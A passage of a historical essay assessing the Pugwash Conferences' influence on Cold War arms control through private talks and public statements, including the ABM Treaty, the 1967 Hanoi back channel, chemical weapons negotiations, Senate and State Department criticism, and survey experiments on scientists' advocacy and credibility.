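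Much of this persuasion took place in a smaller group that had grown out of Pugwash. Szilard had long wanted talks between Americans and Soviets alone, and had written to Khrushchev. In August 1960 Topchiev told him that the Soviet Academy of Sciences would host such a meeting, and it took place in Moscow right after that year's Pugwash conference. Szilard was ill, so the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty took over his correspondence. The meeting developed into the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, whose members were generally closer to their governments than the average Pugwash participant. But in the early 1960s, according to Evangelista and colleagues, the State Department barred advisers to the US arms control agency from pursuing such contacts under the auspices of Pugwash.

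Three years after Udaipur, the Soviet leadership still rejected the American argument, at least officially. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defence at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. A year later his government agreed to discuss both kinds. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each to defend only two areas, with at most 100 interceptors per area.

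The Soviet position therefore did change, which is not clear in the case of the test ban. According to the scientists, their Soviet colleagues gradually accepted the argument and passed it on to Soviet leaders. They were well placed to do so. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group from 1964, was a senior figure in the Academy, and Rotblat (2001) describes the Soviet participants as influential with decision-makers.

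Evangelista found a report in the Academy's archive in which Millionshchikov reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash. It is valuable because he wrote it for his superiors, not for Western admirers. But he wrote it to justify continued state support, and it is dated 24 September 1972, four months after his government signed the treaty. Because the treaty was popular and covered a subject he had been discussing for years, he was likely to claim some of the credit. The report shows that Soviet scientists thought such a claim would be believable in Moscow, but it does not show that the claim was true.

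Kubbig, as quoted in Kraft and Sachse, credits the Pugwash scientists with a fairly modest role. He calls them "icebreakers" and their conferences places for exchanging scientific knowledge. The word "icebreakers" suggests that they opened the way for governments but didn't decide what governments did.

Hawks argue instead that the Soviets changed their minds because they faced a race against superior American technology, and that the lectures on stability had little to do with it. The timing supports them. On 24 June 1968 the US Senate voted down an attempt to delay an American missile defence system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready for talks. American leaders also had their own reasons to settle. In August 1969 the next version of their system survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie.

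These explanations can both be partly right. Fear of a costly race is a good explanation of when the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate, but a weaker one of what the two sides agreed. A government that merely feared falling behind might have tried to catch up, or asked for limits on offensive missiles alone. For the Soviet Union to accept a treaty that left the Soviet population largely undefended, someone in Moscow had to understand the argument for it. Private talks between scientists are a plausible source of that understanding, but not the only one, because McNamara had made the same argument to Kosygin in person.

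Soviet scientists also heard conflicting expert opinions from the West. Evangelista points out that Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both veterans of the wartime bomb project, took opposite sides on missile defence. A Soviet official who wanted a scientific argument for building defences could easily have found one from an American scientist.

In October 1967 the American physicist Richard Garwin, who opposed missile defence and knew Pugwash well, wrote that its conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", although he admitted that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important". His letter, which Rubinson found in Bernard Feld's papers, dates from less than a year before the Soviet Union changed its position, so if the education eventually mattered, Garwin was writing too early to see it. His comment is still a useful check on recollections written after the treaty had turned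 out well.

The Vietnam War interrupted the study group's meetings but did not end them. Its members met again in Moscow at the end of 1967, with Henry Kissinger among the Americans, well before the formal negotiations on missile defence. The group was active in the years that mattered most for the treaty. Rotblat therefore overstated the interruption when he argued that Pugwash was sturdier than this more official offshoot, which he said broke up over Vietnam.

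Twenty years after making that argument, Rotblat put it more broadly, writing that Pugwash had kept an informal link open when the Vietnam and Afghanistan crises interrupted official relations. This overstates the interruption during the Vietnam War, when the American and Soviet governments negotiated the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and signed it in 1968. The informal link would have been of great value if the governments had stopped talking altogether, but they had not. By the early 1970s they were talking so much that Pugwash lost some of its appeal. Feld, who led the American group, recalled in 1981 that it had come to seem "less and less interesting, because there were a lot of channels for discussion".

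### The channel to Hanoi

In June 1967 several people active in Pugwash met in Paris and discussed how to get peace talks started in Vietnam. One of them, the French biologist Herbert Marcovich, knew Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, the president of North Vietnam, had stayed at Aubrac's house near Paris in 1946 and become godfather to his daughter. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the US government, was also at the meeting and told officials in Washington what the group had discussed.

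The result was a back channel, a private route for messages between governments outside official diplomacy. Marcovich and Aubrac flew to Hanoi in July as private citizens. Ho received Aubrac as an old friend, and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, held the serious discussions. He told them that talks could begin once the United States stopped bombing the North, and that it need not announce the halt. The second point mattered because Johnson did not want to appear to be giving in.

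The two Frenchmen reported to Kissinger, who reported to Washington. In August the Americans gave them a reply to take back. The United States offered to stop the bombing on the understanding that this would lead promptly to productive talks, and said it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause.

North Vietnam refused to let the two intermediaries return to Hanoi, saying that American raids made the city too dangerous. The intermediaries gave the message to North Vietnam's representative in Paris instead. American aircraft had attacked Hanoi heavily in the days before he received it, and in September his government rejected the offer as an ultimatum. Kissinger and the intermediaries kept trying until late October, when the representative would no longer see them.

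Private citizens carried an offer from the president of the United States to the government he was fighting, and brought back an answer. No other episode in the history of Pugwash shows such direct access to governments. It is also the clearest failure of the four episodes. Peace talks opened in Paris in May 1968, but other events explain them better. North Vietnam and its allies had launched the Tet offensive that January, American opinion had turned further against the war, and Johnson had announced in a single evening that he would partially halt the bombing and would not run for re-election.

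The channel did not end the war, but it did affect policy in one way, by leading the administration to work out a position that it then used in public. In a speech at San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, while the channel was still open, Johnson made almost the same offer that the Frenchmen had carried. American officials went on citing the "San Antonio formula" for months.

Privacy made the attempt possible but also weakened it. Neither government could easily have opened such talks in public while demanding that the other give way first. But because so few people knew of the approach, nobody adjusted the bombing to suit it until too late. The North Vietnamese sensibly gave more weight to the bombing than to a deniable message. A visible pause in the bombing would have been more convincing, because it would have hurt Johnson politically at home.

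It is also debatable how much credit Pugwash deserves for this. Hanoi agreed to the contact because Aubrac was a friend of Ho, and they had not become friends through any conference. Pugwash provided a meeting where someone who knew Aubrac could talk to someone who knew McNamara. Bringing such people together is useful, but an organiser can't plan for it.

Johnson had kept his distance from Pugwash itself. In 1964 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused a request for the customary presidential greeting to its conference, objecting to the "banality" of a repeated blessing. Rubinson attributes the coolness to Johnson's fear of anti-communist critics and to his view that scientists should stay out of national security policy. Yet three years later Johnson used a channel that had started among Pugwash participants, which suggests that a government can distrust an organisation and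 still use the people who meet there.

### Chemical weapons

The work on chemical weapons was slower and much less dramatic. From 1974 Pugwash held a series of workshops, many of them in Geneva, where governments were negotiating a ban. Chemists, arms control specialists and advisers to the official delegations attended. An adviser could therefore hear an idea at the weekend and raise it with his ambassador on Monday.

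The problems suited private discussion because many were technical. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War but is also routinely used to make plastics. Banning it outright would close factories, but a treaty that ignored it would leave a known weapon uncontrolled. Negotiators eventually defined chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Inspectors then need a way to check factories without exposing commercial secrets, and chemists can usefully discuss how to do that before diplomats take positions.

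Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Kraft and Sachse cite Robinson and Kaplan for the view that Pugwash was influential in efforts to prohibit chemical and biological weapons. Few people knew the subject better than Robinson and Kaplan, but this evidence again comes from insiders.

Some of the ideas also had other origins. The 1972 convention on biological weapons already defined those weapons by purpose, so the chemical negotiators had a model. Part of Pugwash's contribution may also have come through published work. Lüscher traces the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) back to Pugwash networks. In the 1970s SIPRI published a large study of chemical and biological warfare, with Robinson as a principal author, that any delegation could consult. When an idea appeared both in a closed workshop and in a published book, it is hard to say which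 one negotiators got it from.

Politics determined the timing of the treaty, through events that owed little to workshops. In April 1981 the negotiators were already waiting for the Reagan administration, and the treaty took nearly twelve more years. In that time, Iraq used poison gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish citizens, the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice in 1987, and the Cold War ended.

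The more defensible claim is that the workshops improved the treaty's contents and had solutions ready when governments finally wanted them. This was close to what Rotblat had hoped Pugwash could do for arms control in general. The claim would be fairly easy to test, unlike most claims about private influence, because the workshops left reports and the negotiators left working papers and successive drafts. A historian could look for proposals that appeared first in a workshop and later in a delegation's paper, and check whether the people who wrote the paper had attended. If the paper also reused the workshop's wording, that would be stronger evidence than memoirs.

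### Why the influence is hard to measure

The habits that made private talk possible also limited the evidence about it. Kraft and Sachse describe the minutes of the Continuing Committee as usually cursory, often little more than a list of agenda items. Its members preferred to do business in person or by telephone, and avoided putting sensitive matters on paper because they knew intelligence services were interested in the meetings. Many government records on nuclear policy also remain classified.

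One of Rotblat's stories shows how misleading the written records can be. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked the committee to send delegates to a Soviet-sponsored disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea as an obvious propaganda exercise, and the committee declined. Rotblat recalls that Topchiev later took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. A historian with a complete set of minutes would conclude that Topchiev wanted Pugwash at the congress. The only evidence that he did not is Rotblat's own recollection.

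The documents that survive were often written to persuade. Lüscher shows that Soviet participants had to convince Western colleagues that they had influence in Moscow, and convince the Party that the meetings served Soviet interests. Their report on the 1960 Moscow conference stressed how firmly they had defended official policy. A scientist who had changed his mind after listening to an American would have been foolish to say so in such a report. The archives may therefore understate how much Soviet participants learned, while overstating how useful the meetings were to the state.

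Western participants had their own reasons to sound influential. The American group was usually short of money, and funders would have been less likely to support a conference they expected governments to ignore. In 1963 the group approached about thirty foundations, and at least fifteen turned it down or did not reply.

A document known to have reached a government may still have changed nothing there. In 1963 the West German physicist Gerd Burkhardt and his East German colleague Max Steenbeck wrote a joint paper on the division of their country for the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik. They wrote some passages together and set out their disagreements in separate ones. This was bold at a time when their governments would hardly speak to each other. Alison Kraft's preliminary work in official files indicates that politicians in both German states discussed the paper, but she leaves open whether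 it had any wider influence.

People also tend to remember the proposals that governments later adopted. At the same conference, a working group urged governments to negotiate a zone without nuclear weapons in Czechoslovakia, Poland and the two Germanies. Governments never created the zone, and few people now mention the proposal. Pugwash has discussed hundreds of ideas since 1957, and some were bound to resemble later policy even if no official ever listened. A list of successes is therefore weak evidence of influence without a list of the proposals that governments didn't adopt.

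The deeper difficulty is that there was only one Cold War, and Pugwash was in it. A treaty that follows a private meeting is weaker evidence for the meeting than it looks, as some invented figures show. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the talks helped or made no difference. He believes that governments would have reached a treaty with a probability of 70 percent if the talks helped, and 50 percent if they did not. When the treaty arrives, he should raise his confidence that the talks helped from 50 percent to

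0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 58 percent.

The treaty is very weak evidence that private discussion changed what governments did, because governments that wanted a treaty would often have reached one anyway. Only details such as who heard what and when could make the evidence much stronger.

Rubinson's account of Washington provides the nearest thing to a comparison. American participants had good access under Kennedy and much less under Johnson, yet Johnson's government concluded the treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons and did preparatory work for talks on missiles. This counts against any claim that Pugwash was indispensable, but the comparison is rough because the two presidents faced different circumstances, and individuals such as Doty and Kissinger kept contacts in Washington that the organisation had lost. Many participants also belonged to government committees, the study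 group and other unofficial dialogues, so it is rarely possible to tell which of their roles had the effect.

Because of these problems, Kraft and Sachse suggest focusing less narrowly on influence and considering other signs of Pugwash's importance, including its long life. That may be a sensible way to write its history, but longevity is a poor substitute for evidence of influence, since an organisation can also survive because its members enjoy the meetings and its sponsors don't ask for results. Anyone deciding whether to hold closed meetings today will want to know what Pugwash achieved on war and peace, but Evangelista, commenting on Kraft and Sachse's volume, finds many of the chapters "curiously devoid" of discussion about this.

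If private talk did change policy, it probably did so more in Moscow than in Washington. Evangelista has argued that a centralised state gives outsiders little access but can act quickly once an idea reaches its leaders. His archival findings fit this argument. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred organisations that were more openly friendly to communism, and Pugwash prevailed because Khrushchev, whom Szilard had met and written to, overruled the ministry. In Washington an idea had to get past agencies, Congress and rival scientists such as Teller, and Soviet scientists could follow much of that debate in print. American scientists had no comparable way to learn what their Soviet colleagues were telling the Kremlin, so the private meetings were more useful to the American side.

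## What public statements achieved, and whether they brought the charge of partisanship

Public statements should be easier to assess than private talks, because anyone can read them and see who responded, but Rotblat gave differing impressions of how they were received. In 2001 he recalled that thousands of scientists in many countries had endorsed the Vienna Declaration of 1958. In his 1981 paper for the Pugwash newsletter, however, he admitted that the media took little notice of the statements Pugwash issued after its conferences.

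### Who took notice

Both can be true. The Continuing Committee had mailed the declaration to scientists and asked for their views, so endorsing it took little effort, whereas an editor had to choose a Pugwash statement over other news. The endorsements may also have come mostly from the Soviet side, since Soviet scientists were far more likely than Western ones to reply, but Rotblat gives no breakdown.

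Rotblat sent British scientists a second questionnaire asking why so few of them had replied to the first. According to Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, 90 percent answered, perhaps because Rotblat had enclosed a stamped envelope. Of these, 48 percent favoured Pugwash, 27 percent opposed it and 25 percent were indifferent. The most common reason for not answering the first time was having mislaid the form (18 percent), but almost as many (17.5 percent) did not want to be involved in anything political. Only 7.5 percent said they disagreed with Pugwash's ideas.

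Newspapers were interested in Pugwash from the start, but not necessarily in its statements. The *New York Times* put the first conference on its front page on the morning of 11 July 1957, several hours before Pugwash released its statement. The headline was about how wary the scientists were of telling the world what they knew. Later statements had some support in Washington. In 1962 Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia endorsed that year's conference statement, which called full disarmament "realistic and urgent". But his endorsement is in the *Congressional Record*, where few voters would have seen it.

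Rotblat's remark about the media was also a little too pessimistic. Six months before he made it, the Pugwash newsletter had reported that statements from the 1980 conference at Breukelen, in the Netherlands, received wide notice in many countries. Rotblat himself cited one of them, from a medical group, as an example of the factual material Pugwash should produce. Editors may have been more interested in doctors' descriptions of the effects of a bomb than in another appeal to negotiate. That winter the British Pugwash group also filled a London hall of about 250 seats for a public session with five speakers, including Calogero, who would soon argue against seeking publicity.

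Pugwash did not need newspapers to publish a technical text. In August 1959 it held a conference on biological and chemical weapons, and in October the journal *Nature* printed the conference's statement over three pages. *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959) has 26 authors, four of them from the Soviet Union. They include Theodor Rosebury, an American bacteriologist who had worked on germ warfare for the US government during the Second World War, and Martin Kaplan, who later ran Pugwash and did much of its work on these weapons.

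Most of the public would not have seen this statement, but the biologists and chemists who read *Nature* could judge it, and some of them advised governments. Readers also had a list of specialists from both blocs they could write to. There is no good evidence that the statement changed any government's policy. It probably helped establish Pugwash in a field where the organisation would be active for decades, a modest result but more than most conference communiqués achieved.

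### Ninety-seven laureates

At its Warsaw conference in August 1982, Pugwash marked its twenty-fifth anniversary with an appeal addressed to everyone. Ninety-seven Nobel laureates signed the appeal, Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982). (The heading of the French version, Pugwash's *Les dangers de la guerre nucléaire* (1982), gives 96, but the covering letter and a count of the names both give 97.) Fifty-one were from the United States, 20 from Britain and six from the Soviet Union. All 97 had won their prizes for physics, chemistry or medicine. One signatory, the French biologist André Lwoff, had also signed the statement in *Nature*.

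The laureates asked governments for a "stand-still freeze" on nuclear arsenals, including the development of new weapon technologies, as a first step towards disarmament. They urged scientists to become directly involved in preventing nuclear war, and "all peoples" to support measures against the nuclear threat. They wrote that disarmament was technically possible and that "all that is lacking is political will". William Epstein had said the same, almost word for word, at the Rehovot symposium a year earlier, but the symposium had recommended a low profile.

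Collecting signatures was a sensible way to avoid an old difficulty. Each laureate could decide whether to sign, so nobody had to negotiate the text with the participants, and a general or diplomat who came to Warsaw did not have to sign it. But the heading describes it as a declaration of "the Pugwash Movement" as well as of the laureates, so he could not entirely avoid being associated with it.

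On 8 September, eight days after the conference ended, Poland's ambassador asked the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva to circulate the declaration as an official document. Every delegation would then have received it, which Pugwash could not have arranged with a newsletter. But the ambassador represented a government that had imposed martial law nine months earlier. The Reagan administration opposed a freeze, which it thought would preserve Soviet advantages, while Brezhnev had proposed one that May. An American official who wanted to dismiss the declaration, which 51 American laureates had signed, could point out that Poland had submitted it.

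Neither superpower froze its arsenal. The declaration may have encouraged the existing freeze campaign, but that campaign was already large before the laureates signed. The method still appeals to scientists. Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* reported 129 Nobel laureates and 44 nuclear experts among the signatories of a similar appeal from Chicago in 2025. Such numbers are good evidence of what eminent scientists think, but not of whether governments listen to them.

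### Fifteen conclusions from the Senate

The best-known attack on Pugwash came from the Internal Security Subcommittee of the US Senate, which investigated communist influence. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who led its work on scientists, presided in 1960 when it pursued the chemist Linus Pauling over a public petition against nuclear tests, signed by 11,021 scientists from 49 countries. According to the FAS newsletter, the subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him collect the signatures and threatened him with prosecution for contempt of Congress. He refused because he expected reprisals against them.

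Nobody threatened Pugwash's leaders with prison, though they had been meeting Soviet scientists for four years. In May 1961 they faced only a 139-page staff analysis, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961). There was enough public demand or Senate enthusiasm for it that the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration considered printing more in *Printing additional copies* (1961).

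The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the staff's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. They fall into five groups according to their target.

| Target | Conclusions | What the staff alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and funding | 1, 2, 4 | Some founders had supported communist causes or were hostile to the United States. Eaton, who sympathised with Soviet policies, made the conferences possible. |
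| Soviet delegates and American innocence | 3, 5, 7, 9, 15 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose disciplined delegates with far more political experience than the Americans, and they tried to lead the meetings. Moscow flattered some Americans with honours. The Americans did not understand how communism operated in science. |
| Pressure for unanimity | 6 | Soviet delegates tried to place American scientists under an international discipline that overrode their duty to their own government. |
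| Use of the meetings against American policy | 8, 10, 11, 13, 14 | The conferences discredited American nuclear policy, weakened scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression and put pressure on Washington. They let in delegations from communist countries that it did not recognise, and the communist press liked them. |
| Secrecy | 12 | A "veil of secrecy" surrounded the proceedings, which went to Khrushchev but never to the American public. |

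Some of this was accurate. Historians have since confirmed that the Soviet state chose the Soviet participants and that they reported to the Communist Party. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who signed the Manifesto, was a leading French communist. Eaton had paid for several of the early conferences, though the committee had publicly broken with him eight months before the analysis appeared. Pugwash did send the proceedings to Khrushchev, but it also sent them to other heads of state.

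The argument from these facts was much weaker. Rubinson points out that the staff relied on favourable coverage of Pugwash in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Communist papers would have praised a meeting that called for a test ban, whoever had dominated it. To show that Soviet delegates had led the Americans astray, the staff would have needed to find positions that American scientists took because of a conference, but many of the Americans had supported arms control since 1945.

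Only three of the staff's fifteen conclusions depend much on public statements. Delegates would have had little reason to press for unanimity without a text to agree on, Pugwash could hardly have discredited American policy around the world without publicity, and the communist press needed something to praise. Two other allegations, about weakening scientists' will and putting pressure on Washington, could apply to public or private talk. The staff could have written the remaining ten, on matters such as Eaton's money and the Soviet Academy's choice of delegates, about a group that made no public statements.

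Pugwash would have found it hard to address both the sixth and twelfth conclusions. Giving up agreed statements would have answered the complaint about unanimity but left the American public knowing even less about the meetings. If Pugwash had published more to answer the complaint about secrecy, the participants would have had to argue about wording or let outsiders read what each had said. A full record would have answered both complaints, since it would have shown the Americans disagreeing, but it would have ended the private conversation that many of them had come for.

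The complaints did not quite contradict each other, because a group can hide its disagreements and then publish a statement that presents it as united. The staff also conceded that their sixth conclusion might not apply to the Moscow conference of December 1960. If they had noticed less pressure there, at least one of their complaints depended on what Pugwash actually did.

The scientists mostly didn't reply. Rubinson finds that leading American members dismissed Dodd's attack, and that it seems to have had no immediate effect on them. Their silence was understandable in 1961, when Jerome Wiesner, who had recently attended the Moscow conference, was advising President Kennedy. But it was probably a mistake, because the allegations outlasted Kennedy's presidency. As president, Lyndon Johnson had little reason to be seen helping Pugwash. He had given Dodd his place on the subcommittee, and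 once said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism.

Rotblat gave a fuller answer forty years later. He wrote that the Soviet Union was campaigning for nuclear disarmament while building up its own arsenal, and that Pugwash wanted disarmament for different reasons. In that climate, critics saw Westerners who talked to Soviet scientists about peace as communists, or at best dupes. He maintained that the Soviet Academy sent people who were not afraid to speak their minds. This is a good reply to the charge that Pugwash took orders, but it doesn't answer the milder charge that its work was useful to Moscow anyway.

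The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament up to October of that year. At 107 pages, the report was nearly as long as the subcommittee's earlier one. Other politicians seem to have been less interested, since Rubinson found no comment on Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964. In October 1964, a *New York Times* editorial said that policymakers in Washington and Moscow gave Pugwash serious attention.

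### Complaints from the State Department

Public statements hurt Pugwash more with American diplomats, whose complaints were also more specific. After Pugwash met at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, in September 1964, its Continuing Committee told the press that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior expert on the Soviet Union, wrote to Bernard Feld, who led the American group. According to Kraft and Sachse, Thompson called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies" and doubted that the whole exercise was useful.

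Feld thought this unfair. The biologist Bentley Glass told him that the Soviet participants had not tricked anyone, and that the State Department was overestimating support for the fleet at home. Glass had a point about the support, because Johnson let the plan lapse before the end of the year. Franklin Long, a chemist at Cornell, conceded that the statement was "rather hard on the American position" but did not think it mattered. In his reply to Thompson, Feld accepted that the Soviet side might gain "some small propaganda advantage", but he thought the benefit of talking to some of the best minds in Eastern Europe easily outweighed it.

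But Pugwash could have held those talks without giving newspapers one working group's opinion of a NATO plan. The better defence of the public statements was that Soviet scientists needed something to show for the trip. After the 1967 conference in Sweden, another senior diplomat, Foy Kohler, complained about a one-sided statement from the committee. He understood that the Americans regarded it as "bacon" for their Soviet colleagues to bring home. Those colleagues had to persuade the Communist Party that the meetings served Soviet interests, so without statements Pugwash might have pleased the American government but lost Soviet support.

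Some American participants shared the diplomats' worries. The physicist Alvin Weinberg reminded Feld of a conference where the Soviet delegates had "relentlessly and skillfully" presented their view and insisted on their own wording. His account is much better evidence of pressure than anything in the *Daily Worker*, because he sympathised with Pugwash. He also thought Pugwash was most useful when people in the State Department could use it to try out ideas that were not yet official policy. They would be unlikely to do so if they expected the next communiqué to embarrass them.

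Before the 1965 conference in Venice, Rotblat asked Feld whether a statement on Vietnam would do too much damage in the United States. Feld treated the conference as a test and argued for the establishment's view more than he normally would have. Thompson still complained that the Venice statements criticised the United States and never the Soviet Union, and warned that the government would probably "not look with sympathy" on future meetings unless Pugwash balanced its statements or gave them up.

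It is harder to say what Pugwash lost as a result. The State Department considered cutting off funds, but the American group's finances improved in 1965 and 1966, when the Ford Foundation began to give it substantial support. Johnson's coolness toward Pugwash was more general than any quarrel over wording, so the White House's refusals to send greetings can't be counted simply as a penalty for public statements. The first refusal came in September 1964, while the Karlovy Vary conference was still in session and before the statement that annoyed Thompson. Johnson also sent no greeting to the Addis Ababa conference in December 1965, although its subject was science in poor countries.

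The statements were therefore one reason officials kept their distance, but not the only one. The clearest harm was that Pugwash lost goodwill among the diplomats who might have used the conferences. Rubinson concludes that the American members gave up some influence to stay independent. They did stay independent of Washington, but if Weinberg and Kohler were right about how the committee drafted its statements, they were not always as careful to stay independent of Moscow.

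### Which complaints lasted until 1995

The Warsaw conference of 1982 brought bad publicity as well as 97 signatures. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that September, the executive office of Pugwash (1982) called the conference "a bruising but necessary affair". The writer, evidently Kaplan, complained of a "malicious" article by Flora Lewis in the *New York Times* and the *International Herald Tribune*. He suspected she was partly annoyed that someone had missed an appointment with her. The *Herald Tribune* had printed Pugwash's answer, but the *Times* had not yet done so. He added that he and Feld needed support "in our present difficulties".

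People still remembered the Warsaw conference thirteen years later, when Pugwash and Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize. Kreeger's *Nobel Peace Prize Signals New Beginning For Pugwash* quotes the Nobel Committee as honouring their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". Eric Breindel, the editorial-page editor of the *New York Post*, was scornful in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995), where he reported that the organisation's governing body had refused to move the conference out of Poland or to dissociate Pugwash from the repression there.

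So Breindel was attacking Pugwash for staying silent about Poland. He made the silence look worse by comparing it with the previous year, when the Council had condemned Israel in ten points for bombing Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. This comparison is the most convincing part of his article. An organisation that never comments on events can stay silent about Poland without seeming to take sides, but once it has condemned one government, people will reasonably ask why it has spared another.

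A defender could say that the Osirak raid involved nuclear facilities, on which Pugwash had some expertise, while martial law was a domestic matter. Pugwash could also hardly condemn its hosts and expect Polish or Soviet scientists to come back. Both points are fair, but the second explains the bias rather than denying it. Calogero had warned that Pugwash could appear biased "by omission", and by 1982 it did, having left out a whole subject rather than just a sentence.

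Much of Breindel's other material was old, including Russell's hostility to America, Joliot-Curie's communism and Eaton's interest in Soviet trade. Breindel also quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official under Reagan, who thought most members had probably been dupes, and Pierre Lellouche, a French politician who said he was "perfectly scandalized" by the award. Lellouche had a more recent grievance too, because the Nobel Committee had aimed the prize partly at French nuclear tests, and he had advised Jacques Chirac, the president who resumed them.

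The conservative campaigner Schlafly (1995), in *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, was more worried about private influence. She considered the 1960 Moscow conference the most important because Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow went on from there to the Kennedy administration. Rostow had told the conference that a test ban was urgent, and she held that he then carried out this "Pugwash objective" in office. She credited closed meetings with more influence than most historians of Pugwash do.

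She also claimed that Eaton had insisted on holding most of the conferences outside the United States to avoid the American press. It is easy to invent motives for closing meetings, but this one is hard to believe, because Eaton gave interviews about "his" scientists and complained in 1966 that anti-communists had "clamped down on publicity".

In 1995, critics were thus still making the complaints of 1961 about the founders, Eaton and Soviet manipulation. Only Schlafly still raised secrecy, in remarks about the press, and neither writer mentioned pressure for unanimity. Breindel added examples from particular statements and campaigns, including one against Reagan's planned missile defences. The statements evidently gave critics new examples, but critics did not need them to accuse Pugwash of partisanship.

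### Would silence have helped?

Pugwash's Soviet participants and Eaton's early money were enough for Dodd and Schlafly to charge it with partisanship, and it would have had both without making public statements. In 1966 Long passed on a rumour from Italy that communists had taken over Pugwash there. The rumour was based on the names on a poster for a meeting. Feld checked the names and found one definite communist, who was Polish.

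Silence could also have strengthened suspicions that the CIA funded Pugwash. In 1967 newspapers revealed that the agency had secretly funded student, academic and cultural organisations, and the American Pugwash group anxiously checked its accounts. Feld was sure that it had received nothing, but Pauling claimed, without evidence, that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the agency in 1961. A group that met behind closed doors and never criticised American policy might have found such stories hard to deny in Europe.

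Avoiding public statements would probably have helped Pugwash more with officials. The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group included several of the same people but did not campaign in public. Well-connected Americans such as Paul Doty and Henry Kissinger kept taking part in it while the State Department was complaining about Pugwash. The comparison is imperfect, because the group was smaller and its members had better contacts to begin with. But it suggests that American officials tolerated private talks with Soviet scientists more easily than public criticism that came out of them.

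### Experiments on advocacy and trust

Historical cases like these can't separate the effect of a statement from everything else people knew about Pugwash. To isolate that effect, an experiment can show similar people different statements from the same scientist, as John Kotcher and colleagues did in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They gave 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six social media posts, which ranged from a plain finding, through a general call for action, to support for a specific policy.

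The scientist's credibility was high for five of the six posts, including one that favoured limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the posts. Advocacy in itself therefore seems to have done little harm to his credibility.

The experiment could have missed small losses. With about 206 people reading each post, a comparison of two posts has the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

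2.8 × √(2/206) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations,

where the standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. A smaller drop might not matter after one post, but Pugwash issued statements for decades.

Floyd Zhang studied a more partisan act in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023). *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang showed a message about the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans and an unrelated message about the journal to the rest. Among Donald Trump's supporters, the message about the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature*, cut requests for its articles on vaccines by more than a third, and lowered trust in scientists generally. Biden's supporters gained little or no trust, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

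The endorsement hurt *Nature*, which lost readers on one side and persuaded almost nobody. If the same applies to Pugwash, it supports Calogero, since the hawks he most wanted to attract were the most likely to take offence. But Pugwash did not endorse candidates. Its statements on test bans were closer to the policy posts in Kotcher's experiment. Its attack on the NATO fleet took a side in a dispute between governments, and perhaps falls between a policy post and an endorsement.

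Later work also suggests that the degree of partisanship matters. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed 1,700 Americans profiles of scientists with different political posts. Respondents found the neutral scientists most credible. Credibility fell as the posts became more strongly political in either direction, and fell most among people on the opposite side. But when Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025), about half thought that scientists should be more involved in making policy. People may approve of this in general and still find a scientist less credible for recommending something they dislike.

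None of these researchers tested diplomats or generals, who read statements as part of their job and can find out who drafted them. The researchers measured reactions to one message from a scientist or a journal, usually within minutes, whereas officials formed their view of Pugwash over years. No respondent had to consider whether a scientist had written the message with colleagues from an enemy state.

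An older experiment comes closer to that situation. In 1986 the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They described the same plan to everyone, but told some that it came from Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts and some that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those who were told it was Reagan's plan, 90 percent thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 percent of those told it was the analysts' and 44 percent of those told it was Gorbachev's.

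If officials reacted the same way, the Soviet names on a Pugwash statement could have made even a balanced proposal look one-sided. That would have been unfair to the scientists, but they had some control over whether it happened. The 51 American laureates of 1982 had a good chance of being seen as independent experts until the Polish government delivered their declaration.

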